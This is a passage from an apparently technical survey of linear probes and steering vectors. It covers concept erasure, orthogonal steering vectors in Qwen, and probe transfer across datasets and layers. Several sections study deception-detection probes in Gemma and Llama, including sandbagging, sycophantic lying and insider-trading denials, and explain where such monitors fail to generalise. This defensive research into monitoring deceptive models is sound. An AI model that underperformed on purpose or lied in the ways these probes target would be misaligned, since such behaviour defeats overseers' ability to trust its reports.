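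The earlier two-coordinate example with correlated noise shows why INLP needs more than one round. The mean difference was (1, 0), and the best probe was (1, −0.9). INLP removes the probe's direction and keeps the component along (0.9, 1). The class averages still differ along that line, so a second probe reaches an AUROC of 0.63. A second round would remove this component too, leaving nothing of the activation. Ablating (1, 0) instead leaves only the second coordinate, whose average is the same in both classes. LEACE also equalises the averages, and its mean squared change is about a third of that from ablating (1, 0) (0.44 compared with 1.25, for balanced classes).

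If a probe has cosine c with the current mean difference, projecting out the probe leaves √(1 − c²) of the mean difference's length. With c = 0.3 in every round, 52 per cent of the length would remain after 14 rounds and 19 per cent after 35. A single mean difference can therefore produce a long list of successful probes, because each round removes only part of it.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, reran the GloVe experiments with a single projection along the mean difference. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the two gender classes to 50.6 per cent, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach about the same level. They attribute the gap to INLP's use of a support vector machine, whose weights depend mainly on the examples near the boundary between the classes.

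The later INLP rounds do not seem to remove subtler traces of gender. After 35 rounds, the similarities between word vectors matched human judgements better than before, with the correlation on a standard test rising from 0.373 to 0.489. A single projection had almost no such effect, but when Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed it with 34 random ones, the correlation averaged 0.478. The improvement therefore seems to come from having fewer dimensions, whichever ones are removed. The non-linear classifier also recovered gender slightly less often after the one projection (81.6 per cent) than after all of INLP (85.0 per cent).

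With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives at most one dimension fewer than the number of classes. *LEACE* applied both methods to part-of-speech information in BERT, an older language model, using 18 tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier still beat the majority baseline, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The two methods also led to different conclusions about the model, since INLP disrupted BERT's predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP's effect is hard to attribute to parts of speech because it removed hundreds of dimensions.

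#### When equal means are not enough

The theorem covers convex losses, so it does not apply to AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the class means are equal. Suppose every negative example scores 0, while 80 per cent of positive examples score 1 and the rest score −4. Both classes average 0, so logistic regression would give this score no weight. Yet the AUROC is 0.8, and a threshold at 0.5 would classify 90 per cent of a balanced sample correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe the same weakness, noting that a few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of its examples. They propose replacing the mean with a kind of multidimensional median, but this takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

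An AUROC above 0.5 after a LEACE edit therefore does not contradict the theorem. It may also arise because the class means were estimated from a finite sample and differ slightly from those of new texts. Researchers should check the class means on held-out texts and plot the scores before treating such an AUROC as evidence of a second encoding.

### A test of independence

The theorem does not show that a concept has only one encoding. Suppose two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, each have a mean of +1 for formal texts and −1 for informal ones, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each coordinate separately encodes formality. The mean difference is (2, 2), and projecting it out leaves only h₁ − h₂, which averages zero in both classes, so a single projection removes both encodings.

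INLP would also stop after one round here, because the best first probe is (1, 1). It would find only one direction even though the concept has two encodings. In the previous example, it found two directions even though the concept shifted a single coordinate. The number of rounds can therefore overstate or understate redundancy.

A better question is whether a second score adds information to the first. In the example, each coordinate alone separates the class averages by 2 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.92. Adding the two coordinates doubles the gap between the averages but multiplies the noise by only √2, which raises the AUROC to 0.98. If the noise is shared, so that the two coordinates are always equal, the sum has twice the gap and twice the noise, and the AUROC stays at 0.92. For a noise correlation of ρ in between, the AUROC of the sum is

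Φ(2 / √(1 + ρ))

which is 0.95 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.93 at ρ = 0.9. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular throughout, so the cosine cannot tell these cases apart.

With balanced classes, readout similarity is 1 when the noise is shared and 0.5 when it is independent, so it does distinguish the two extremes. But it mixes agreement due to the label with agreement due to the noise, and only the second matters for the test. One should therefore correlate the two scores separately within the formal texts and within the informal ones.

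Probes usually differ in strength. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances between the class averages on the two scores, in within-class standard deviations, and let ρ be the within-class correlation. If the scores are normally distributed with the same covariance in both classes, the best combination of the two separates the classes by D, where

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

If d₁ is the larger distance, the second score adds nothing to the first when ρ = d₂/d₁. In the example with correlated noise, the two INLP probes have distances of 2.29 and 0.49 and a within-class correlation of 0.21, which equals d₂/d₁. The second probe therefore adds nothing to the first, even though it detects formality with an AUROC of 0.63 on its own.

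If the first probe is already the best possible linear probe, this holds for every other probe, because the first already combines any information the others could add. The test is therefore of little use for a sequence of INLP classifiers. It is better suited to two probes obtained separately, such as formality vectors from two laboratories. One would score a held-out set of texts with both probes, fit a two-input classifier to the scores from half the texts, and compare its AUROC on the other half with that of the better probe alone.

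A score unrelated to formality can improve detection by cancelling noise in the first score, as the second coordinate did in the example with correlated noise, so an improvement does not always mean a second encoding. One can recognise this from the weights, because the two-input classifier gives the weaker score a positive weight only when ρ is below d₂/d₁. A negative weight means that the score helps by being subtracted. Independent encodings should each detect the concept alone and both receive positive weights.

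If both probes already have an AUROC of 0.99 or more, the test leaves little room for improvement. It then needs harder texts, on which each probe makes mistakes, to show whether they make the same ones. Even a clear positive result shows only what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses both encodings. Testing that would require ablating each direction separately and then both together.

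### Eight hundred orthogonal steering vectors

A July 2024 experiment on steering used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. The experiment began with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer ordinary requests in code when added at layer 8. An unsupervised search had found this vector by looking for additions that change the activations at layer 16 as much as possible.

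A second vector was then trained by gradient descent so that adding it at layer 8 reproduced the first vector's effect on the layer-16 activations, averaged over token positions. After each training step, a projection removed any component along the first vector. Each later vector was trained the same way and kept orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The procedure yielded 1,558 mutually orthogonal vectors before the new ones shrank toward zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code. Up to about the 700th, the model's next-token distribution on the training prompt was almost the same as with the first vector. Beyond about the 1,000th, most vectors no longer produced code.

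The new vectors were much longer than the original, with lengths near 20, and those tried at length 7 had no visible effect. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from reading its outputs, but the behaviour carried over to prompts not used in training.

#### Could one direction explain all of them?

An early explanation was that the model has a single coding direction and that each of the 800 vectors contains some of it. The rest of each vector would be harmless noise that differs from vector to vector, so the vectors could still be orthogonal. In one version, each vector would have a cosine of about 0.3 with the coding direction.

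That figure is too high, because the squared cosines between a given direction and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1. At most 11 of the vectors can have a cosine of 0.3, and if 800 of them have the same cosine, it can be at most 1/√800, or 0.035. For comparison, a random vector in 2,048 dimensions has a typical cosine of 0.022 with any given direction.

A cosine of 0.035 is possible because the vectors are long. A vector of length 20 with that cosine has a component of 0.7 along the coding direction. The original vector, at length 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to have the same component. But if a component of 0.7 is enough, a vector of length 0.7 along the coding direction should also make the model write code, even though the vector the search found was ten times as long.

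Averaging the vectors tests the proposal more directly. If the layers between 8 and 16 respond linearly, and vectors v₁ to vₙ all cause the same change at layer 16, their average causes that change too. This holds whether the vectors share one direction or differ by components in the downstream null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath give the second explanation for equivalent steering vectors in general. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, so averaging shortens the vector without changing its predicted effect.

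The table below compares this prediction with the observed results. A predicted effect of 1 equals the effect of a single vector at full length. The lengths are approximate.

| Vector added at layer 8 | Length | Effect if the response is linear | Did the model write code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| One vector, scaled down | 7 | 0.35 | No |
| Average of the first 2 | 14 | 1 | Sometimes |
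| Average of the first 3 | 12 | 1 | No |
| Average of the first 20 | 4.5 | 1 | No |
| Average of n, multiplied by √n | 20 | √n | Yes |

The outcomes vary with vector length rather than with the predicted effect, so the model's response must be nonlinear at these magnitudes. Nonlinearity is unsurprising for vectors about three times as long as the original.

The last row is also evidence against the opposite view, that each of the 800 vectors acts separately. One version of this view proposed that each vector stands for a different token common in code, and that the model plans its answer around that token. Multiplying the average of 20 vectors by √20 is the same as adding all 20 at a length of about 4.5 each. A single vector has no visible effect even at length 7, so if the 20 vectors acted separately, adding them at this shorter length should have had no visible effect either.

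Every row would fit a simple nonlinear rule in which the model writes code whenever the added vector's component in a certain subspace of about 800 dimensions has a length of at least about 14, whatever its direction. Every long vector in the subspace would then work, short ones would fail, and averages would work only after rescaling. This rule describes the results but is not an established mechanism. It predicts that reversing the sign of a vector would make no difference, which would be easy to test.

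#### The remaining explanations

Storing several copies of a common concept could help a language model. The model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share directions, and it could use whichever copy interferes least with the other concepts present. But 800 copies of one concept would take up 39 per cent of the dimensions at layer 8. If the copies are real, the activations should vary along them when the model writes code without steering, which the experiment did not check.

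Alternatively, the vectors may be artificial inputs that do not arise when the model processes ordinary text. They are unusually long, which supports this view, but the training did not penalise length and might have found shorter vectors if it had. The vectors also work on new prompts, but this shows only that they do not exploit a quirk of the training prompt, since an artificial vector can also have a general effect.

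A third explanation is that the differences between the vectors disappear by layer 16. On an unrelated prompt, the layer-16 activations under different coding vectors had high cosines with one another, while those under random vectors did not. Training rewarded matching activations at layer 16, so some convergence was inevitable, but the activations also converged on a new prompt, which explains why the behaviour carries over. The vectors therefore give no evidence of 800 separate routes to the output, because their effects have largely merged by layer 16. It is still unexplained why so many perpendicular inputs at layer 8 lead to similar activations at layer 16.

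Someone repeating the experiment could begin with a mean difference between code and ordinary text instead of the vector from the unsupervised search. If the model has only a few genuine coding directions, far fewer than 800 vectors should work when every later vector is made orthogonal to those directions. The experiment should also penalize the length of each new vector and include random vectors of length 20 for comparison.

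### Vectors from other examples, seeds and methods

Later studies do not repeat the count of 800, but several have found nearly orthogonal steering vectors for the same behaviour by changing the training example, the random seed or the method. These studies did not require the vectors to be orthogonal.

The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes steering vectors, each fitted to a single prompt by gradient descent. Vectors from different prompts had very low cosine similarity, yet interpolating between two refusal-suppressing vectors did not raise the training loss. The midpoint between two orthogonal vectors of equal length is only 71 per cent as long as either, so here, unlike in Qwen, averaging worked despite shortening the vector.

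This makes it unlikely that each prompt led to an isolated solution, but it does not show whether the vectors act through one encoding or several. In the earlier four-coordinate model, adding e₁, e₂ or any point between them raises the output by 1, even though e₁ and e₂ act through separate coordinates. Two vectors that share an active part and differ only by inert components would behave the same way.

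Steering vectors trained on different examples could have a low cosine because they learned different things. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, ruled this out by changing only the random seed. They trained steering vectors in Gemma 3 12B so that a codename, a random six-letter string, would stand for a numerical function. The training data contained only the function's inputs and outputs, and the test was whether the steered model could describe the function in words or code. Vectors from five training runs on the same function had low cosines with one another.

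The vectors also had low cosines with the obvious candidate, the average activation on mentions of the real function minus the activation on the codename. In early layers, this simple difference worked well too. Wang and colleagues suggest that training finds a representation of the concept that the base model already has. If so, the vectors should share a component that produces their effect, and the low cosines mean that this component makes up little of their length.

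If training starts from a random vector, some of the differences between seeds may be left over from that starting vector, as with probes trained without a penalty. Splitting the vectors with the Jacobian, or retraining with a small penalty on their length, would show how much of the difference remains without this leftover part.

Vectors from different methods can be even less similar in direction. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compared manually constructed vectors for making a model write like a given author with vectors that a trained network predicts for the same purpose. Over 203 validation samples, the average cosine between the two was between −0.03 and −0.05 at each of three layers. Both kinds were between 18 and 36 per cent as long as the activations they modified, so, unlike in Qwen, they did not differ greatly in length.

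The paper concludes that a steering vector does not have to match one privileged style direction, though such a direction may still exist. It also notes that it lacks a control comparing vectors from separate sets of texts by the same author. If two manually constructed vectors for one author were also nearly orthogonal, the low cosine between methods could just be noise from estimating a vector from a few texts.

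Low cosines are even harder to interpret when the vectors come from different layers. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors for Gemma-3 12B from two question sets and from a pooled set had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another. A vector from a third question set aligned with none of them but still changed behaviour on one of the other sets. But it acted at layer 3, much earlier than the others. Later layers could turn its effect into a change along the other vectors' direction, so the model may have only one encoding at the depth where those vectors act.

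## Testing a probe on other layers and other contexts

Running two probes on each other's data tests whether they detect the same thing. Transfer accuracy measures how well a probe trained on one layer or context classifies activations from another. If a formality probe trained on e-mails classifies chat messages as well as one trained on chat messages, either probe works for chats, regardless of the cosine similarity between them.

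### The transfer matrix

Researchers with several datasets can train a probe on each and test every probe on held-out examples from all of them. The scores form a matrix with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal entries are the scores of probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on, and each is normally the highest in its column. The baseline is chance, an AUROC of 0.5.

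*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) built such matrices for deception in the Gemma 3 models. One dataset contains factual questions with a system prompt that tells the model to answer honestly or falsely. Another contains role-play scenarios in which a character has to deceive, and the third contains answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. The table gives the AUROCs for the 4-billion-parameter model.

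| Trained on | Tested on ordered lies | Tested on role play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered lies | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| Role play | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.00 |

The role-play probe works fairly well on the other two datasets, but probes trained on those datasets are at chance on role play. Transfer therefore has to be tested in both directions.

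A two-coordinate example shows how this asymmetry can arise. Suppose formal and informal e-mails differ by an average of 2 on each coordinate, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Formal and informal chats differ in the same way on the first coordinate, but the second contains only noise, with a standard deviation of 3. The best e-mail probe is (1, 1) and the best chat probe is (1, 0). On e-mails, the chat probe has an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the e-mail probe. On chats, the e-mail probe's AUROC is only 0.67 because its score includes the noisy second coordinate, while the chat probe's is 0.92. The cosine between the probes is 0.71 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the test data.

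A probe with an AUROC well below 0.5 still separates the two classes, but ranks them in reverse. The ordered-lies probe scores 0.215 on contradicted beliefs, so reversing its sign would give 0.785. Some property that accompanies deception in one dataset must accompany honesty in the other. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the same comparison gives 0.147, or 0.853 after reversal. Kumar concludes from the larger models' matrices that different types of deception become increasingly disjoint with scale. But two unrelated directions would give an AUROC near 0.5, so this result shows a strong relationship with the opposite sign.

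### Rankings, thresholds and offsets

AUROC suits the matrix better than accuracy because it does not change when every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose an e-mail probe gives informal e-mails an average score of −2 and formal ones +2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. A threshold at 0 classifies 98 per cent of them correctly. Differences in topic and layout between chats and e-mails might add 5 to every chat's score. Nearly every chat would then score above 0, and accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, although the AUROC would still be 0.998. Bajwa and Poesio chose AUROC partly for this reason, since thresholds are not comparable between estimators or between the training data and new data.

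Someone who needs yes-or-no answers can keep the probe's weights and refit only the threshold on a few labelled chats. Without labels, one can subtract each context's average activation, which makes the average score 0, and use 0 as the threshold. This works if the classes are balanced. If 90 per cent of the chats are formal, the average score is well above the midpoint between the classes, and using it as the threshold misclassifies about a third of the formal chats in this example.

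Centring doesn't change the AUROC within one context, but it can when researchers pool contexts. If a probe ranks e-mails perfectly and chats perfectly but scores every chat above every e-mail, its AUROC on an equal mixture is 0.75.

If researchers standardise the coordinates before fitting a probe, rescaling can change the probe's direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, use the training set's standard deviations to scale both the training and test sets, so the probe keeps the same direction in the residual stream. Using the test set's own standard deviations would change the relative weights of the coordinates, and the results in the matrix would no longer be for the original probe.

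### The retained share

A low transferred AUROC may mean only that the target dataset is hard for every probe. The retained share corrects for this by comparing the transferred probe with the target's own:

retained share = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (own AUROC − 0.5)

The result is 1 if the two probes do equally well, 0 if the transferred probe is at chance, and negative if it reverses the ranking. In Kumar's table, the result is 0.75 for the role-play probe on ordered lies and 0.02 for the ordered-lies probe on role play.

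Near the ceiling, this formula makes transfer look better than it is. With a transferred AUROC of 0.90 and an own AUROC of 0.98, the retained share is 0.83, yet the transferred probe misranks 10 per cent of pairs and the target's own probe only 2 per cent. The separation scale avoids this compression by converting each AUROC into a distance:

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Solving the earlier formula for normally distributed scores, AUROC = Φ(s/√2), for s gives the distance between the class averages in within-class standard deviations. The two AUROCs correspond to distances of 1.81 and 2.90, so the transferred probe retains only 0.62 of the separation. For the role-play probe on ordered lies, the share falls from 0.75 to 0.40.

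The separation scale, d′, is also imprecise when a probe's AUROC is very close to 1. An AUROC of exactly 1 gives an infinite d′, and one that rounds to 1.00 can correspond to any d′ above 3.6. Kumar's probe for contradicted beliefs has an AUROC of 1.00 on its own data, so we cannot calculate how much of that separation the role-play probe retains. A harder test set, on which both probes make mistakes, would make the comparison possible.

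Ying and colleagues show that if the target's own probe is the Fisher discriminant, the retained share, measured as the ratio of the two separations, equals the readout similarity, a kind of cosine computed with the within-class covariance of the target data. In the example with e-mails and chats, the retained share is 0.71 when the chat probe is tested on e-mails and 0.32 when the e-mail probe is tested on chats. The plain cosine is also 0.71 because the noise in the e-mail data has the same size in every direction.

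### Truth probes across tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) compared probe angles with transfer scores on seven question-answering datasets. Its logistic-regression probes were trained on labels from a second language model to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. The main experiment used activations from the last layer (28) of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at the token that ends the answer.

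Probes trained on TriviaQA, NQ or SimpleQA, three datasets of factual questions, also worked on the other two. Probes trained on biology and mathematics mostly failed on other datasets. The cosine between probes was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ and below 0.5 for most other pairs. Pairs with a higher cosine tended to lose less AUROC in transfer (r = 0.59), and cosine explained about 35 per cent of the variance in the loss. The seven datasets give 42 transfer scores but only 21 cosines, because each cosine applies in both directions, so the stated p-value of 0.00004 probably overstates the evidence.

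Azizian and colleagues call cosines below 0.5 near-orthogonal, but in 3,584 dimensions a cosine of 0.5 is about 30 times the standard deviation for random vectors, so many of these pairs may overlap substantially. They also found that probes trained with an L1 penalty mostly relied on different coordinates, which they take as further evidence of orthogonality. But an L1 penalty often selects one coordinate from a correlated group, so two probes can use different coordinates and still give similar scores.

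Azizian and colleagues attribute the failures to activations from different tasks forming separate clusters. A gap between clusters adds a constant to a task's scores, which can't by itself lower the AUROC within that task but can make a threshold set on other tasks unreliable. When they trained probes on six tasks and used the default threshold on the seventh, the probes classified 34 per cent of incorrect answers as correct on average, and at least 69 per cent in the worst fifth of runs. A more cautious method of setting the threshold cut the average to 9 per cent, but the probes then identified only 24 per cent of the correct answers.

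#### A probe trained on every task

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* disputes the inference that concepts are separate if a probe fails to transfer between them. It tested logistic-regression probes at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and worked well on the other four.

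The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two sets of lies. In the first, the model lied sycophantically, changing its answer to agree with the user. In the second, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements went against the user's expectations and counted as lies. But a single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. The paper concludes that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single domain does not find it.

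A joint probe can also succeed when the tasks share no direction. Suppose truth shifts only coordinate 1 in one task and only coordinate 2 in another, with the other coordinate held constant. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) do not transfer at all, but their sum, (1, 1), works on both tasks. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes did about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. They take this as evidence that the probes are orthogonal, arguing that overlapping probes would interfere when added. But probes that point the same way would reinforce one another, so the result does not show how much the probes overlap.

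A stronger test is to train the joint probe on every domain except one and test it on that one. When Azizian and colleagues did this, performance dropped substantially on all seven tasks. They also tried to build a probe for the held-out task by combining the other six probes with the best possible weights. The combined probe did worse than the task's own probe, even though they chose the weights using the held-out task's labels. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* acknowledges that its general directions may be superpositions of specific ones, and warns that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

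In Llama-70B and Llama-8B, the probe directions became less similar after post-training, and the probes transferred less well. Probes for other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions, and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

#### Why readout similarity predicts transfer so well

On these truth datasets, readout similarity predicts transferred AUROC almost perfectly, and plain cosine does much worse. The size of the gap depends on details of the procedure. For the same model and layer, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that plain cosine explained 56 per cent of the variance, while Ying and colleagues report 44 per cent. Plain cosine is better at ranking the pairs by AUROC than at predicting AUROC linearly. Its rank correlation with AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.97 for readout similarity.

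The fit is nearly perfect because the best probe's scores were practically the labels. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the best probe for each target separated the two classes by at least 22 within-class standard deviations on the data used to fit it. Another probe's readout similarity to the best probe is therefore nearly the correlation between that other probe's scores and the labels. With balanced classes, this correlation is s/√(4 + s²), the same as their formula for readout similarity.

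Readout similarity to such a probe and transferred AUROC thus measure almost the same thing: how well the first probe's scores match the target's labels. Their agreement confirms that weighting by covariance is correct, but the similarity does not predict transfer from independent information. Anyone with enough labelled target data to compute this similarity could also compute the AUROC directly.

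### Low cosines that do not prevent transfer

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argue that the angle between directions explains which ones transfer. For each dataset, they computed a mean difference between correct and incorrect answers in five models. They scored the candidate answers to each multiple-choice question and chose the one with the highest score. This needs no threshold, because anything that adds the same amount to the scores of all of a question's candidates doesn't change which one is highest.

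The next table shows how well a direction from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, worked on TruthfulQA and on the biology questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Gains are in percentage points over choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

| Model and target | Cosine with the target's own direction | Gain with ARC direction | Gain with own direction |
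|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, TruthfulQA | 0.30 | 12.9 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, TruthfulQA | between −0.09 and 0.09 | 8.6 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | −0.02 | 4.8 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, biology | 0.25 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, biology | between 0.04 and 0.16 | 20.4 | 0.0 |

For TruthfulQA, transfer is consistent with the angle between the directions. The ARC direction does best in Gemma, where the cosine is highest, but even there it achieves only a third of the gain from TruthfulQA's own direction. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that gains below about 8 points are not statistically significant, so there may be no transfer in Qwen.

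For biology, cosine similarity does not match the effect on accuracy. In Qwen, the ARC direction is nearly orthogonal to the biology direction but raises biology accuracy by 20 points, while the biology direction adds nothing. In Gemma, the ARC direction has similar cosines with the TruthfulQA and biology directions, but it does much worse than the TruthfulQA direction on TruthfulQA and much better than the biology direction on biology.

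This is probably because the biology direction is a poor estimate. Armstrong and colleagues note that MMLU offers only 10 to 30 suitable examples per subject, some of them borderline, whereas they used 50 questions for ARC. Estimation noise lowers both the cosine with any other direction and the target's own score. In Qwen, the gain from the biology direction is zero, so a retained share based on these gains cannot be calculated. Before using the target's own probe as a ceiling, researchers should check that more training data would not improve it much.

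Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured how much noise of this kind affects angles. They computed mean differences for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, from stories written by language models. With 8 stories per side, two vectors for the same concept, computed from separate sets of stories, had a cosine of 0.39–0.47, depending on the model. Even so, the median AUROC on new stories was 0.81–0.93. With 128 stories per side, the cosine rose to 0.91–0.93 and the AUROC to at least 0.985.

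Two directions estimated from 8 stories each would have an average cosine of about 0.4 even if the underlying directions were identical. A published cosine is hard to interpret without this reference value. One can obtain it by splitting each training set in half and taking the cosine between the directions estimated from the two halves. If the cosine between datasets is no lower than the cosines within them, it is not evidence that the underlying directions differ.

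These vectors also transferred well once they were well estimated. When Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, one genre or one of the two models that wrote the stories, the median AUROC on the omitted stories was between 0.993 and 1.000. But all the stories came from the same pipeline, so this is an easier test than moving from exam questions to TruthfulQA.

### Investigating a failed transfer

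A probe's weights combine everything that helped it classify its training data, and some of that may not help on other data. Yoo and Skapars tested whether this explained the failures of a deception probe at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe, trained on role-play scenarios, had an AUROC of 0.874 on a model's denials of insider trading, 0.706 on its reports about the same trades, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

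They then limited the probe to a few of the 100 leading principal components of the role-play activations. At each step, they added the component that most improved the AUROC on part of the target data, but still fitted the weights on role play alone. The AUROC rose to 0.929 on held-out trading reports with about 15 components, and to 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. Probes trained directly on the targets, within the same 100 components, scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

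The role-play data therefore contained a direction that separates honest from deceptive answers in the other datasets, but the full probe mixed it with components that did not transfer. The full probe's low AUROC on trading reports did not mean that role-play deception and deceptive reports were unrelated. However, this search needs labels from the target dataset, so it can help explain why a probe fails but can't produce one for a context without labels. When a language model chose components from their descriptions, without seeing target data, the AUROC reached 0.881 on trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

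More varied training data can serve the same purpose. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumar's probes fell to chance when the model answered in unusual styles, such as slang or pirate speech. After Kumar added four such styles to the training data, the mean AUROC on four other styles was 0.983. Deception was still linearly readable under every style, although the original probe had failed to detect it.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the ARC direction did not help to choose among answers that a model had written freely to TriviaQA questions, with accuracy of 35.3 per cent using the direction and 36.0 per cent without it. They attribute this to format. The ARC answers were short phrases, while the generated answers were often full sentences, so the final token came from a different kind of text. They did not test this explanation by estimating a direction from full sentences. They also treat correctness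 in HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, as roughly orthogonal to factual correctness because the ARC direction lowered accuracy there. To show this, they would need to measure the cosine between the two directions, since a bad estimate or a format mismatch could also lower accuracy.

### From one layer to another

The same matrix can be built with layers instead of datasets, by training a probe at every layer and testing it on the activations of every other layer for the same held-out texts. The probes need no conversion because all layers of a model add to the same residual stream. Two different models don't share coordinates in this way. Average activations change with depth, so it is again appropriate to score the probes by AUROC or with a refitted threshold.

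A probe can keep working even if the concept's direction changes between layers. If the blocks between layers 10 and 20 add nothing along the probe's weight vector w, every text keeps its layer 10 score, no matter how much the blocks add in other directions.

Suppose that at layer 10 the mean activations for formal and informal texts differ by (3, 0), with noise of standard deviation 1 on both coordinates. Later blocks add 9 to the second coordinate of the difference, making it (3, 9) at layer 20, and leave the noise unchanged. This turns the mean difference by 72 degrees, but the layer-10 probe, (1, 0), has an AUROC of 0.98 at both layers. The layer-20 probe, (1, 3), is almost perfect at layer 20 but drops to 0.75 at layer 10, where the second coordinate contributes only noise.

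At layer 20, the early probe achieves only 0.32 of the separation of that layer's own probe, even though its separation has not fallen since its original layer. The ratio is low because the concept has become easier to read along another direction. In a layer matrix, one should therefore compare a transferred score with both the probe's score at its original layer and the score of the target layer's own probe. The early probe loses separation when later blocks write noise along w or cancel the concept's component along it.

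Kumar applied a probe's weights to the activations of a new layer and also trained a new probe at that layer on the original dataset. Comparing the two can show why the old probe fails there. If the old weights fail and the new probe works, the concept is still readable but its direction has changed. If both fail on another dataset, changing the layer is not enough to fix the problem.

Kumar used this procedure to check whether probes transferred poorly between deception datasets because each was used at the best layer for its training data. Retraining at the best layer for the target data lowered the mean AUROC by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and by 0.028 in the 27-billion-parameter one, so the choice of layer probably wasn't the main reason for the poor transfer. However, the averages include AUROCs below 0.5, where a decrease can mean a stronger reversed relationship between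 the probe's scores and the labels.

Kumar also reports remaining gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 below the targets' own probes. The published matrices imply larger gaps even before retraining, about 0.42 and 0.58, so the reported sizes are unreliable. The best layer was not well defined either. In the 27B model, its 95 per cent interval ran from layer 9 to layer 61 of 62. A full layer-by-layer matrix would avoid the need to choose a single layer.

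### Probes that share a confound

A high transfer score shows that two probes rank the same examples similarly, but both may be detecting something other than the intended concept. Kumar found a likely case within a single dataset, where between 29 and 41 per cent of the answers labelled as instructed lies may not have been lies, because the model answered correctly despite its instructions. In the 4B model, the probe detected these examples as well as it detected real lies, with an AUROC of 0.999 for these examples and 0.998 for real lies. It could be detecting an intention to deceive, or just the presence of an instruction to lie. Two probes trained on such data could transfer perfectly to each other and both fail on a model that lies without being told to.

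Closely related concepts cause a similar problem. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built directions from translated word pairs in Qwen3-4B. They found that the direction from Italian to Portuguese also partly separated French Wikipedia texts from Spanish ones, which they attribute to structure that the Romance languages share. A good score on French and Spanish therefore would not show that a direction represents the difference between those two languages.

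To test whether a probe detects a concept or its confound, we need examples where one is present without the other. Bajwa and Poesio included such examples in their sycophancy data. In 29 per cent of the non-sycophantic examples, the user was right and the model honestly agreed. A probe that detects only agreement would score these examples as sycophantic.

The dataset in which true statements count as lies does the same for truth and honesty. A probe trained on it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, so it had partly learned whether a statement was true, but with the sign reversed. This would have been hard to discover from data where all the true statements were also honest.

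## Swapping steering vectors between contexts, token positions and layers

A cross-applied intervention tests whether a steering vector from one context works in another, much as the transfer matrix does for probes. The test steers the model in context B with the vector from context A and compares the effect with that of B's own vector. If a formality vector from e-mails makes chat replies as formal as a vector from chats does, with no more change to unrelated text, either vector can be used to steer chats. As with probes, the swap has to be tested in both directions.

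### Setting up the swap

The test uses the same prompts from B under four conditions: no steering, B's own vector, A's vector, and several random vectors of the same length as A's.

A's vector may have less effect in B than in A because B is hard to steer with any vector, so B's own vector is needed for comparison. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* steered Gemma-3 12B to acknowledge hints about the answer in its written reasoning. The size of the effect depended mainly on the type of hint in the test prompts and much less on the type used to build the vector. Some vectors had no effect in the setting they came from but worked in another.

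As with probes, one can express the result as a share of the effect of B's own vector. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* does this for vectors moved between models. In one part of its evaluation, it reports the share at only one of three layers, because at the other two the target model's own vector had no positive effect above 0.1 in any of 18 pairs.

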